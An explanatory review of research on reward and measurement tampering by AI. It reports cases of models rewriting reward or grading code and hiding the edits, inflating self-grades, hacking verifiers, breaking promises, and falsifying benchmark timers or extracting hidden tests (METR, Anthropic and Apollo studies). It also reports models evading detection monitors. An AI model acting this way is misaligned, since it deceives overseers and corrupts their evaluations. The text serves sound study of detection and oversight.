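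One proposed remedy is to add training cases that fool an observer. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to deceive colleagues who watch the video and supplies the correct answers. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator uses flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer gets the answer wrong, so training favours the translator.

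The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a much more thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter can pass any test that a human operator sets. It fails only when the AI uses something that no person understands, such as a fact about transistors that lets the AI corrupt memory under conditions that look harmless. No operator could have staged a Rowhammer attack, for example, before engineers discovered Rowhammer.

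Christiano and colleagues also look for ways to penalise the simulator for how it reaches its answers. The simulator needs the finished forecast of the video, whereas the translator needs only the facts about the diamond, which the predictor should work out earlier. A penalty on using late results might therefore favour the translator. But suppose a robber first rigs the camera to show the diamond permanently, and will steal it only if nobody could find out. The simulator's false answer is then available before the translator's true one, because once the predictor has worked out that the camera is rigged, it can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it.

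These counterexamples don't show that training would produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can construct any plausible case in which it fails, because they want one that works however capable the AI becomes. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%.

ARC's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, focuses on how a model arrives at a prediction. The model may predict that the camera will show a diamond because the diamond will be there, or because someone will tamper with the camera. A detector might flag the prediction if the calculation behind it differs from the usual one, even though nobody can interpret that calculation.

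### A vault made of Python code

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces datasets for experiments on measurement tampering, where an AI manipulates several measurements so that a failure looks like a success. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome.

The measurements always match the truth in the trusted set, as on the nights when the owner is there with her probe, but they may be wrong in the untrusted set. An example whose measurements are all positive is a "real positive" if the outcome is good and a "fake positive" if the outcome is bad. The detector has to separate the two without being given the true outcomes of the untrusted examples. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

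The first dataset consists of short Python programs. Each starts with a diamond object in a list called the vault, and then a "protector" and a "robber" each run some code. Three measurements check the highest shine of any item in the vault, the highest hardness of any item, and whether the vault's printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the functions that report shine and contents. The robber then removes the diamond, but all three measurements remain positive.

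The researchers wrote 29 easy templates for these actions and 76 harder ones. The easy templates never produce a fake positive, and the trusted programs use only these. Each version of the dataset has 5,000 trusted programs for training and 20,000 untrusted ones, 10% of which are fake positives.

### Reading the model's calculations

Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, including the falsified ones. Most of their methods then add a probe, a simple classifier whose input is the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output). Training the probe only on trusted examples brings back the problem of the two reporters, because in those examples "the diamond is in the vault" and "all measurements are positive" are always both true or both false.

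The method that worked best on most of the datasets uses disagreement between measurements. If some of an example's measurements are positive and others are negative, someone has probably tried to tamper with them and failed. The method trains a probe to distinguish these inconsistent examples from trusted ones, then applies it to untrusted examples in which every measurement is positive. The probe can detect successful tampering if it looks enough like failed tampering inside the model.

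Another method removes the unwanted answer from the activations. The researchers average the activations over untrusted examples with all measurements positive, and again over the remaining untrusted examples. The difference between the averages gives a direction, which they scale to a vector *n* of length 1. They then replace each set of activations *z* with

*z* − ⟨*z*, *n*⟩*n*

where ⟨*z*, *n*⟩ is the amount of *z* that lies along *n*. A linear probe can then no longer find out whether the measurements are all positive. When the researchers train one on the trusted set, it has to use some other difference between good and bad outcomes, ideally the diamond itself.

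On the vault programs, the probe for inconsistent measurements scored 0.93, and a probe for differences between trusted and untrusted positives scored 0.91. "Exclusion fine-tuning", which retrains the whole model but leaves out the untrusted positives when training the overall verdict, scored 0.89. It was meant to preserve the model's representation of the diamond while removing the link between tampering and the verdict, but a simpler version without the part meant to do this scored 0.90.

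The researchers set a ceiling by training a probe on the true outcomes, which a designer wouldn't have in practice. Their paper is inconsistent about how close the methods came to it on the vault programs. The discussion of results puts every method well below the ceiling, while the summary table lists four that come close. The other three datasets were harder:

| Dataset | True outcome | Measurements | Detection |
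|---|---|---|---|
| Vault programs | The diamond is still in the list | Shine, hardness, printed contents | Up to 0.93, well above simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | The company's account holds the money | The bank's website, a call to the bank, transaction records | Better than baselines, far below a nearly perfect ceiling |
| Texts edited according to a list of conditions | The last condition applies | Positive emotion, predictions and a film reference in the edited text | Better than baselines, below the ceiling |
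| Computer programs | The program is correct | Test cases | No better than simple baselines |

Disagreement between measurements is poor evidence of tampering in the last two datasets. A program with an innocent mistake often passes some tests and fails others, so a probe that looks for inconsistent results learns to recognise ordinary bugs. In the cold store, the thermometer near the doors disagrees with the rest whenever a lorry unloads, so a probe could learn to detect deliveries instead of tampering. The model was also poor at predicting test results. Roger and colleagues don't know how much their methods or unrealistic data contributed to the failures.

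Even at 0.93, a threshold strict enough to catch 95% of the fake positives would also reject about a third of the real ones, if the detector's scores for each group followed bell curves of equal width. However, the researchers were able to set a threshold on the vault programs without true labels. They aimed to let 5% of the fakes through, and the two best probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%.

It is also uncertain what these probes detect. When the researchers replaced Python keywords and other common words with random letters, the scores hardly changed. This suggests that the probes rely mostly on patterns in the generated examples rather than the model's knowledge of code. But they worked about as well on programs with actions absent from the training data, so they had not just memorised the templates.

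The researchers accept that asking a good language model whether the diamond was there would work on some of the datasets, and they used GPT-4 to supply the "true" outcomes for the stories. But they expect this approach to fail when the model can work out more from the data than people can. The training text contains many statements of what people believe about diamonds, but no answers to questions that took superhuman understanding. To imitate this harder situation, they used smaller models, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and trained them on measurements.

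### Models that give false answers on cue

Other researchers have tested whether a model's activations still contain the truth when its answer is false. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They then used probes trained only on questions without "Bob" to look for the right answer in the activations.

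The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. For example, if a model's answers scored 0.9 without Bob and 0.1 with him, the probe would score about 0.81 on the Bob questions. On questions harder than those it was trained on, the probe recovered 75% of the gap. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeats these experiments on recurrent networks, which process a text one piece at a time.

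The result is evidence that a probe doesn't always copy the model's output. But the model had been trained to give false answers when a particular word appeared, and it could already answer the questions correctly. A probe also can't recover a fact that the model never represented, such as the temperature inside an unmeasured pallet.

Mallen and colleagues also tried mechanistic anomaly detection, which detected untruthful behaviour with a score of 0.95. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested a large variety of detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some separated normal from anomalous cases well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They think the technique may suit low-stakes uses but needs further advances before anyone relies on it where missing an anomaly would be serious.

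It isn't clear that anybody has beaten the 2023 scores on measurement tampering. In the most direct attempt, *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) claim only "competitive performance", even though their method doesn't use the untrusted measurements. The method learns several concepts that all fit the training data but give different answers on some new, unlabelled examples.

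In the cold store, one concept might track the air temperature and another the thermometer reading. The two would agree on every night the owner had checked but disagree on a night when ice formed on the thermometer's bulb. Such a method makes the ambiguity between the two reporters explicit, but someone still has to choose between them. The owner could choose by measuring the air with her own probe on a night when the concepts disagree.

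*MechELK* (2026) uses larger models, including one with 70 billion parameters. Its tests cover questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods, "quirky" models, and models whose behaviour changes with context. Because these tests involve false answers rather than false measurements, the results can't be compared with the 2023 scores.

### Using a detector as a check or as a reward

In all the measurement-tampering experiments, the false readings were created before the detector. Roger and colleagues built the tampering into fixed datasets, and no model gained anything by avoiding detection. But one of the main uses they propose for a detector is training an AI not to tamper, and that AI would gain by avoiding detection.

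Uesato and colleagues' detector failed in REALab once it became part of the reward, and a detector for the cold store's thermometer could fail in the same way. Suppose it misses 4% of the ways to falsify the reading. If the owner uses it only to inspect a robot that never trained against it, 4% is a fair estimate of her risk. If the detector sets the reward and the robot tries 500 ways to falsify the reading with ice and coolers, about 20 will escape detection and earn full reward, so 4% is no longer a fair estimate.

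A detector that depends on internal states is also weaker if it is attached to the robot's own network, because training can then change the activations as well as the behaviour. The robot might go on tampering while the pattern the probe detects disappears. With a separate, frozen predictor, the robot can only search for actions that the predictor or its probe misreads. But Roger and colleagues suggest turning the network that chooses the actions into the measurement predictor, which has the advantage that a network able to carry out the tampering must contain some information about it.

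Training against the detector would also remove the examples it learns from. The best probe learns from cases in which only some thermometers are falsified, but a robot that loses reward for inconsistent readings will learn to falsify all of them or none. Roger and colleagues propose that people stage partial tampering themselves, or that a copy of the system generate examples in a safer environment, with a weaker penalty for inconsistency. They also think it may be enough to exclude a fixed share of the most suspicious cases from the robot's training. That would stop the robot from learning from crude tampering, but any tampering the filter missed would still earn full reward.

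A detector can also check a plan before the robot carries it out, because these methods need only the planned actions, not the resulting sensor readings. This matters if a single action could do great harm. But the check adds little if the predictor tends to fail on the most dangerous plans, for instance because the predictor and the planner are the same network.

### What more sensors add

Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent sensors but don't want to depend on them, because a sufficiently capable AI might defeat them all. They would also prefer to avoid a world in which people keep installing cameras to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it.

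Roger and colleagues argue that extra sensors can provide examples of tampering as well as outvote a false reading. If the robot ices three of seven thermometers, the disagreement gives the owner an example to train a detector on, even if the robot later learns to ice all seven. A single detailed measurement, such as a video, can also provide examples, because the shadows, movements and reflections in a poor forgery won't all agree. Roger and colleagues therefore expect tampering to be easier to detect than arbitrary hidden knowledge, though they call this view speculative. Their group's follow-up, *measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, also rates tampering detection as more likely to succeed than the general approach of training a strong model on a weaker model's labels.

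Sensors that fail together, like those wired through one junction box, don't provide this kind of evidence. Signs of interference also don't show who caused it. If a visitor holds a heater against a thermometer and the robot pushes the heater away, the detector may flag the robot for protecting the reading.

Extra sensors also can't measure what has no clear, early sign. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post by the same researchers, gives the example of an AI that runs a power plant, where the likely failures are concrete, such as hacking the meters or buying electricity instead of generating it. A commenter asked about an AI that seized control elsewhere to keep the plant from being shut down. The researchers replied that a gradual attempt should have measurable effects on the small part of the world the AI can influence at first, but that escaping in a few actions is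 a different problem.

Another reader of *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* doubted that people can build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they will want AI to do. The objection is weak for a cold store, where the owner can measure the food's temperature in a dozen ways overnight. It is stronger for scientific research, and Roger and colleagues concede part of it. If people can recognise good research only once the whole problem is solved, even perfect tampering detection won't reveal an AI that is quietly avoiding good work.

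## Experiments with language models that can influence their own grading

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument about the box and the camera assumes an agent that plans to get reward. Alex Turner thinks that training by reward usually won't produce such an agent. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), he imagines a person training an AI to put rubbish in a bin. The person presses a button each time the AI succeeds, and each press strengthens what the AI was doing just before, which was recognising rubbish and picking it up.

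Suppose the AI later works out that it could press the button itself. Turner questions why it would want to, since its past training hasn't strengthened any interest in buttons, and pressing the button would only train it to press the button more. An AI that cares about tidying even has a reason not to press it, because if it came to care about buttons, it would put away less rubbish.

Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward. Cold air, a low reading and a reward of 1 normally occur together in the cold store, so training doesn't favour a robot that wants reward over one that wants cold air. Cohen and colleagues start from the same ambiguity but expect the agent to resolve it by tampering, whereas Turner thinks most agents would have no motive to tamper.

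Turner limits his claim to methods such as REINFORCE that adjust the policy directly, and he accepts that AIXI would seize its reward. If an AI pressed the reward button by accident early in training, the update would strengthen that behaviour too, so he advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can foresee the effect of pressing it. He also says he hadn't analysed language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about rewards before they are trained with rewards. Others dispute the claim itself. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* notes that the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

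Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably chooses getting reward over finishing its task when it can't do both. An experiment that rewards a model for tampering can't show that the model fits this definition, because Turner expects rewarded behaviour to become more common even in models that aren't reward optimizers. Experiments are more informative if they test whether a model tampers when it has never been rewarded for it, or if they change what the model believes about its reward and check whether its behaviour changes to match.

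### A model that rewrote its reward code

In *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model only on milder kinds of cheating, then gave it the chance to tamper with its own reward. The tasks formed a "curriculum" in which each stage offered a more serious way to cheat than the last. At first, the model could earn reward by echoing the user's political views. Later, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete.

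At the end of the curriculum, the model had access to a version of its own training code, including the part that calculated its reward. The researchers never trained the model in this final setting, so it could not have learned there that editing the code increased its reward. It still edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also tried to hide the edit. This was reward-function tampering, like changing the 4 in the cold store's program to a 40.

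A comparison model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials, which suggests a true rate below about 3 in 100,000. The model trained on the curriculum tampered at a rate of 137 in 100,000, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour. Training the model to be harmless as well as helpful didn't significantly change how often it tampered. Training it to stop flattering users reduced tampering substantially, although that training didn't directly target tampering. But the model still tampered more than the comparison model. A developer who noticed and corrected only the flattery could therefore leave some tampering behind.

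Denison and colleagues made the setting favourable to tampering. They deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training, and gave it a hidden scratchpad where it could plan without oversight. They made no claim about how often models would tamper in ordinary use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the result striking but warns that such a training curriculum may not arise naturally.

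The experiment supports Turner's critics less than it first appears to. A model that tampers once in 730 opportunities doesn't reliably choose reward over the task. Its tampering may also be a habit rather than an attempt to get reward, since a model that has earned reward by altering a checklist file might be more inclined to alter other files. But the result does weaken the hope that a model won't tamper unless it happens to tamper during training. If the cold store's owner kept the robot away from the thermometer throughout its training but rewarded it for falsifying delivery records, what it learned from the records could carry over to the thermometer.

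### Models that mark their own work

In Denison and colleagues' test, the model had to find the reward code and decide to change it. Africa and Ting instead let the model set its reward directly. The model writes an answer and grades it from 0 to 1, and this grade, *g*, becomes the reward. Developers already use models to criticise their own answers in training, though usually with more safeguards.

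Africa and Ting's proof that tampering wins, which the thermometer example illustrated with a difference of 0.05 a minute, takes only a few steps here. Let *γ* be the weight that the model gives to a reward one step later, with *γ* below 1. A model that always awards itself full marks collects

1 + *γ* + *γ*² + … = 1/(1 − *γ*)

No policy can do better, because 1 is the highest possible grade. Suppose honest grades average at most *r*. A model that grades itself honestly once, then does as well as possible, collects at most *r* + *γ*/(1 − *γ*), which is 1 − *r* less than the maximum. If an honest grade would average 0.2, grading honestly once lowers the model's total by at least 0.8.

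Africa and Ting tested whether training would produce this policy. They used two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each model trained for 500 rounds under each of three conditions. In the control condition, an outside check set the reward and the model did not grade itself. In the "Honest" condition, the model graded itself but the outside check still set the reward. In the "Selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

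On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Its grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92. When the grade had no effect on reward, the excess was still about 0.55, so control over the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92. On film reviews, the excess in the Selfgrade condition was only about 0.20. When the grade had no effect on reward, the excess was close to zero or negative on both film reviews and arithmetic.

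The figure of 0.55 may overstate the model's overconfidence. Africa and Ting scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can get a low ROUGE score, so a self-grade of 0.7 for such a summary may be reasonable. The comparison between the two self-grading conditions avoids this problem because both use the same prompts and check.

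In the Selfgrade condition, Mistral learned to inflate its grades but still got about 75% of its arithmetic right, whereas Llama mostly abandoned the task. The reward did not depend on the quality of the answers, so training would not have corrected a model whose answers got worse.

This is like asking the cold-store robot to type in the temperature. Typing a false 3 °C counts as input tampering, but it takes no skill and bypasses no protection, because the designer let the robot enter the reading. The result is also weak evidence about the models' goals. A model that happened to give itself a high grade received a high reward, and REINFORCE made high grades more likely. Turner's account predicts the same outcome. Disconnecting the grade from the reward removed most of the inflation at this scale, so the practical lesson is about design. Africa and Ting caution that a more capable model might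 still inflate its grades if it expected them to affect whether people trusted or deployed it.

Models can also influence their grading on programming tasks if they can edit the tests that score them. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), researchers deliberately gave models this access during reinforcement learning. The models rewrote the test function to print a message instead of checking the answer, so any program passed. This is reward-function tampering, but the researchers don't present the setup as typical, and they point out that a developer could more simply stop the model from writing to the test file.

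### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A robot that wants cold air and a robot that wants reward behave alike as long as the thermometer is accurate. To tell them apart, the owner could train two copies of the robot on different manuals. The first manual says that the reward thermometer hangs by the doors but that she cares most about the fish at the back. The second says that the thermometer hangs at the back but that she cares most about the fish by the doors. A robot that wants to please her would cool the back after reading the first manual and the area by the doors after reading the second. A robot that wants reward would do the opposite.

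Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI did something similar with language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's output.

The researchers chose matters of programming style that make no difference to the result, such as single or double quotation marks. They generated thousands of false documents for each belief, in forms such as news articles, company memos and research papers. One copy of a model trained on documents in which the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones. A second copy trained on the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

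(rate of double quotes in the first copy) − (rate of double quotes in the second copy)

If the first copy used double quotation marks 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. To compare results across tasks, the researchers used the difference in log-odds, because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

An earlier version of the experiment used documents about one authority at a time, and it failed. When a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents stating that European law required a certain style, it inferred that the leadership must support the law and adopted the style. Using two authorities with conflicting preferences removes this ambiguity. The documents also describe only what people and graders prefer, not how AI models behave, so a model can't simply imitate behavior described in them.

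To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute the failure to weak training of that version, and note that the original model already leaned towards the grader.

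The team then tested four snapshots from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The increase was clear on two of the team's four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. The snapshots' choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and European law.

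A further test used honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then needed the tool to finish its work. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse. The snapshots broke the promise at these rates:

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
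|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot's 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents, so it already behaved much as if it expected a grader to reward finished work. It became far more honest when it believed that honesty was rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, had similar results.

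None of these models had to tamper with a reward process, and the documents were deliberately false. But the behaviour is hard to reconcile with Turner's tidying AI, which would be indifferent to what made someone press the button. In one transcript the researchers selected as an example, a user asked for an odd number while a block of data showed that the grader would favour an even one, and the late snapshot chose the even number.

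The result still does not meet Turner's definition. A model might follow the grader because its goal is reward, or because its goal is to avoid modification and it predicts that a high score will help. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both. Their evidence for growth during training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks. They had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked, so if another model showed no gap, the documents might be the reason.

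Højmark and colleagues cite supporting evidence that doesn't depend on false documents. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model represents easily hacked environments differently from others, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers pushed the model's activations away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

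### When hacking affects other behaviour

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained to hack. The training rewarded actual tampering, and the models learned to edit the files containing their tests. On a choice between two ways of writing a list in Python, gpt-oss-120b's average shift towards the grader rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15.

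The models seem to have learned something broader than one trick, since the documents never mentioned test files and style has nothing to do with editing them. The difference between the two models also matched Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to pursue reward faster and more openly.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more worrying kind of spread in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to Højmark and colleagues, that study found that rewarding a model for behaviour its developers didn't intend can make it misbehave in situations unlike those in its training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result from later experiments. Misaligned behaviour rose clearly around the time models began to hack, while training runs where the model never learned to hack showed no such rise.

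One proposed remedy is "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable, then remove that statement before using the model. The permission is meant to keep the model from learning from its reward that it should act against its developers' wishes. In the *Shallow Beliefs* experiments, models trained this way hacked but scored about as well on tests of wider misbehaviour as models that had never learned to hack. Højmark and colleagues describe the protection as partial and cite later work in which inoculation prompting still led to undesirable behaviour.

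*Countdown-Code* (2026) studies models that must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that reaches a target. The models can edit the file that checks their answers. The researchers added a note to the training prompts saying that the model was allowed to change the checking function so that it always returned "true". Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, did so in nearly every case during training. When the researchers removed the note after training, tampering almost disappeared.

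Giving a model permission to tamper during training may protect its later conduct, but it doesn't fix the reward. A model that earns nearly all its reward by editing the checking function gets little feedback about arithmetic. Similarly, if the cold store's owner told her robot during training that it could ice the thermometer, the robot might leave the thermometer alone later, but it would have learned little about keeping the store cold.

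*Shallow Beliefs* also tested giving permission through false documents instead of prompts. The model came to state that hacking was compatible with good behaviour and defended this view in debate and under adversarial questioning, but the belief did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. A model can apparently hold an implanted belief firmly in conversation without the belief having the expected effect elsewhere. This is a reason for caution about Højmark and colleagues' test, which relies on the same technique. Shallow belief could cause the test to miss reward-seeking, but it wouldn't easily explain a gap as large as 87% against 9%.

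### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

A model that can't edit its tests can still exploit what they don't check. Many developers now train language models with "verifiable rewards", which come from a program called a verifier that compares an answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests. The verifier has much the same role as the cold store's thermometer.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes tasks in which a model has to infer a general rule from labelled examples. Trained models often skip the rule and list the label of each example instead. The verifier accepts these answers because it checks only the labels, so the models can hack the reward without tampering with anything.

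Moya and colleagues work out when such training makes a model worse. Let *p* be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the share of all answers that are correct is

*p*(1 − *q*)

Training raises the acceptance rate *p* but does not directly limit *q*, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose *p* rises from 60% to 90% while *q* rises from 20% to 60%. The reward increases by half, but the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 48% to 36%.

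The wrong share can grow even though the verifier gives right and wrong answers the same reward. In the simplest version of the mathematics, the model chooses among one correct answer, one wrong answer that the verifier accepts and one that it rejects. It keeps a score for each, and a higher score makes an answer more likely. Training raises the score of each accepted answer in proportion to

(its current probability) × (1 − *p*)

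If the model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and the accepted wrong answer 40%, their scores rise at rates of 0.09 and 0.12. The wrong answer pulls further ahead because it was already more common, and the correct answer would do the same if the percentages were reversed. In a neural network the answers also share parameters, so training that favours correct answers over rejected ones can favour accepted wrong answers even more.

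Nobody can tell from the training record alone whether the verifier has accepted wrong answers, for much the same reason that the cold store's robot couldn't recognise the mirror world. The verifier gives the same rewards either way, so the record would be identical, and any alarm based on it would go off in both cases or in neither. Someone who knows what the task requires may be able to tell the difference.

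### How much auditing corrects

Moya and colleagues therefore add audits, in which someone checks whether an accepted answer is correct. A correction that simply pushes the model away from the wrong answers found in audits can also suppress correct answers, because right and wrong answers share parameters. Moya and colleagues remove the part of the correction that would change how fast total acceptance grows, so any probability that the correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct answers.

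They tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The task was to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt also contained a hint in which the last two digits were right and the earlier ones wrong, so the model could earn full reward by copying it. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the verifier would reject.

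After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new questions, but only 2.2% were correct. The share of correct answers was 97.2% with an audit of every accepted answer, and 95.2% with an audit of one accepted answer in four, chosen at random.

Cutting the audits by three-quarters did little harm, which is encouraging, but the experiment was an easy case. The researchers planted the flaw and the hint, and there was one obvious way to cheat, so auditing one copied hint gave information about all the others. In separate tests on small mathematical models, auditing only a small fixed fraction of the possible errors left many errors in place. The theory also assumes that audits are always right and that the verifier doesn't change during training. In the cold store, auditing a quarter of the minutes that earn reward could mean 360 probe checks a day.

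The accuracy of the audits matters at least as much as their number. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports experiments with a monitor that could recognise only some kinds of hacking. When the researchers penalised the hacks it detected, or left them out of training, the models kept hacking, almost exclusively in ways the monitor couldn't detect. Uesato and colleagues' agent had evaded its detector in REALab in much the same way. Moya and colleagues' audits don't create this problem, because an audit reveals the truth about any answer it examines, so the model can't make a wrong answer look right.

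Gradient routing got better results by letting the model learn to hack in a part of the network that the researchers could remove after training. The model hacked during training without learning to avoid the monitor. Once that part was removed, it hacked less than models trained with any other method tested, and it did the intended task better than the original model. But the researchers had built the tasks so that hacking was impossible on half the prompts, and those prompts differed from the rest in a way the model could learn.

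## What AI systems in real use have done with measured rewards

Outside the laboratory, nobody deliberately gives an agent a chance to tamper, but some agents find one anyway. There are many public reports of tampering by language models that work as software agents, but so far none by controllers that run cooling plants and fusion machines from physical readings.

### Cooling plants and fusion machines

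In 2018 Google and DeepMind let a learned controller run the cooling in several of Google's data centres. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the settings with the lowest predicted use that met safety limits. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%. The controller discarded actions whose effects it couldn't predict with confidence. A local control system then checked each instruction against the operators' limits, and the operators could take over at any time. The engineers also kept the controller within a narrower range of settings than the plant allowed.

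Jerry Luo and colleagues at DeepMind and Google tried reinforcement learning in two commercial buildings, where the controller chose which chillers to run and how cold to make the water. In 2022 they reported energy savings of about 9% and 13%. In 2025 Xianyuan Zhan and colleagues reported energy savings of 14% to 21% in a working data centre. Their controller, which adjusted fans and water valves, had learned from logs of past operation instead of experimenting on the plant. It stayed within the site's safety limits for more than 2,000 hours of tests.

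Fusion researchers have kept the learner even further from real instruments. In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center described a controller for a tokamak, a machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. The controller takes in 92 magnetic measurements and sets the voltages on 19 coils ten thousand times a second. It learned entirely in a simulator, which computed the reward from the simulated plasma, and it stopped learning before the engineers connected it to the machine. A faulty sensor on the machine could still mislead the controller, but could not affect the reward it had learned from. In October 2025 Google DeepMind announced that it would again use a simulator to help develop controllers for SPARC, a larger tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems was building.

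None of these groups reported tampering, and the most likely reason is that their controllers had so few actions available. A cooling controller's reward depends mainly on an electricity meter reading. If the controller can adjust only valves, fans and set points, it can lower that reading only by using less electricity. Like a cold-store robot with no arm and no access to the computer, it has no way to tamper with its measurements.

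Such controllers also get few chances to discover a trick by accident. A controller that makes one decision every five minutes makes about 105,000 a year, so it would need about 950 years to take as many steps as the REALab agents took in training.

A controller could cheat more easily on the temperature limits than on the meter. It could send cold air towards the sensors and let the servers between them run hot, which would save energy while every reading stayed within its limit. It could do this using the control over airflow it already has. The operators might find out only when servers slowed down to avoid overheating. The absence of reported cheating is therefore better evidence that no controller falsified its meter than that every controller cooled the whole room.

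### Software agents in METR's tests

A software agent has a much wider range of actions. It writes and runs its own code, sometimes on the same computer as the program that scores it. The instruments are also programs, which might time some code or count how many tests it passes.

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent models were often hacking its tests. In one case, a model that was supposed to make a program faster altered the timer instead, so the program always appeared fast. This was input tampering, because the model falsified the measurement used to score it. In another case, a model replaced the grading function with one that always returned a perfect score, which was reward-function tampering.

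OpenAI's o3 hacked the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks. On one RE-Bench task it hacked the scoring every time. METR suggested that the rates might differ because models can see the whole scoring program in RE-Bench but usually can't in HCAST. If so, hiding the program helps, at least against a model that has only one attempt to work out how the program works. But the two sets also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the program.

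Asking the model not to hack did not reliably help. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces some of METR's figures for different wordings of a prompt. The model hacked in 80% of attempts with the original wording, and in 95% when it was asked to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

These were evaluations, so the models weren't trained on the scores, but they had already learned from other tasks with automatic scoring. METR's tests weren't designed to encourage tampering, unlike the simulations with delusion boxes and movable blocks.

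A year later, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated often enough to spoil the measurement. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to find out about a hidden set of tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

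The estimate depends on what METR does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting a cheat as a failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

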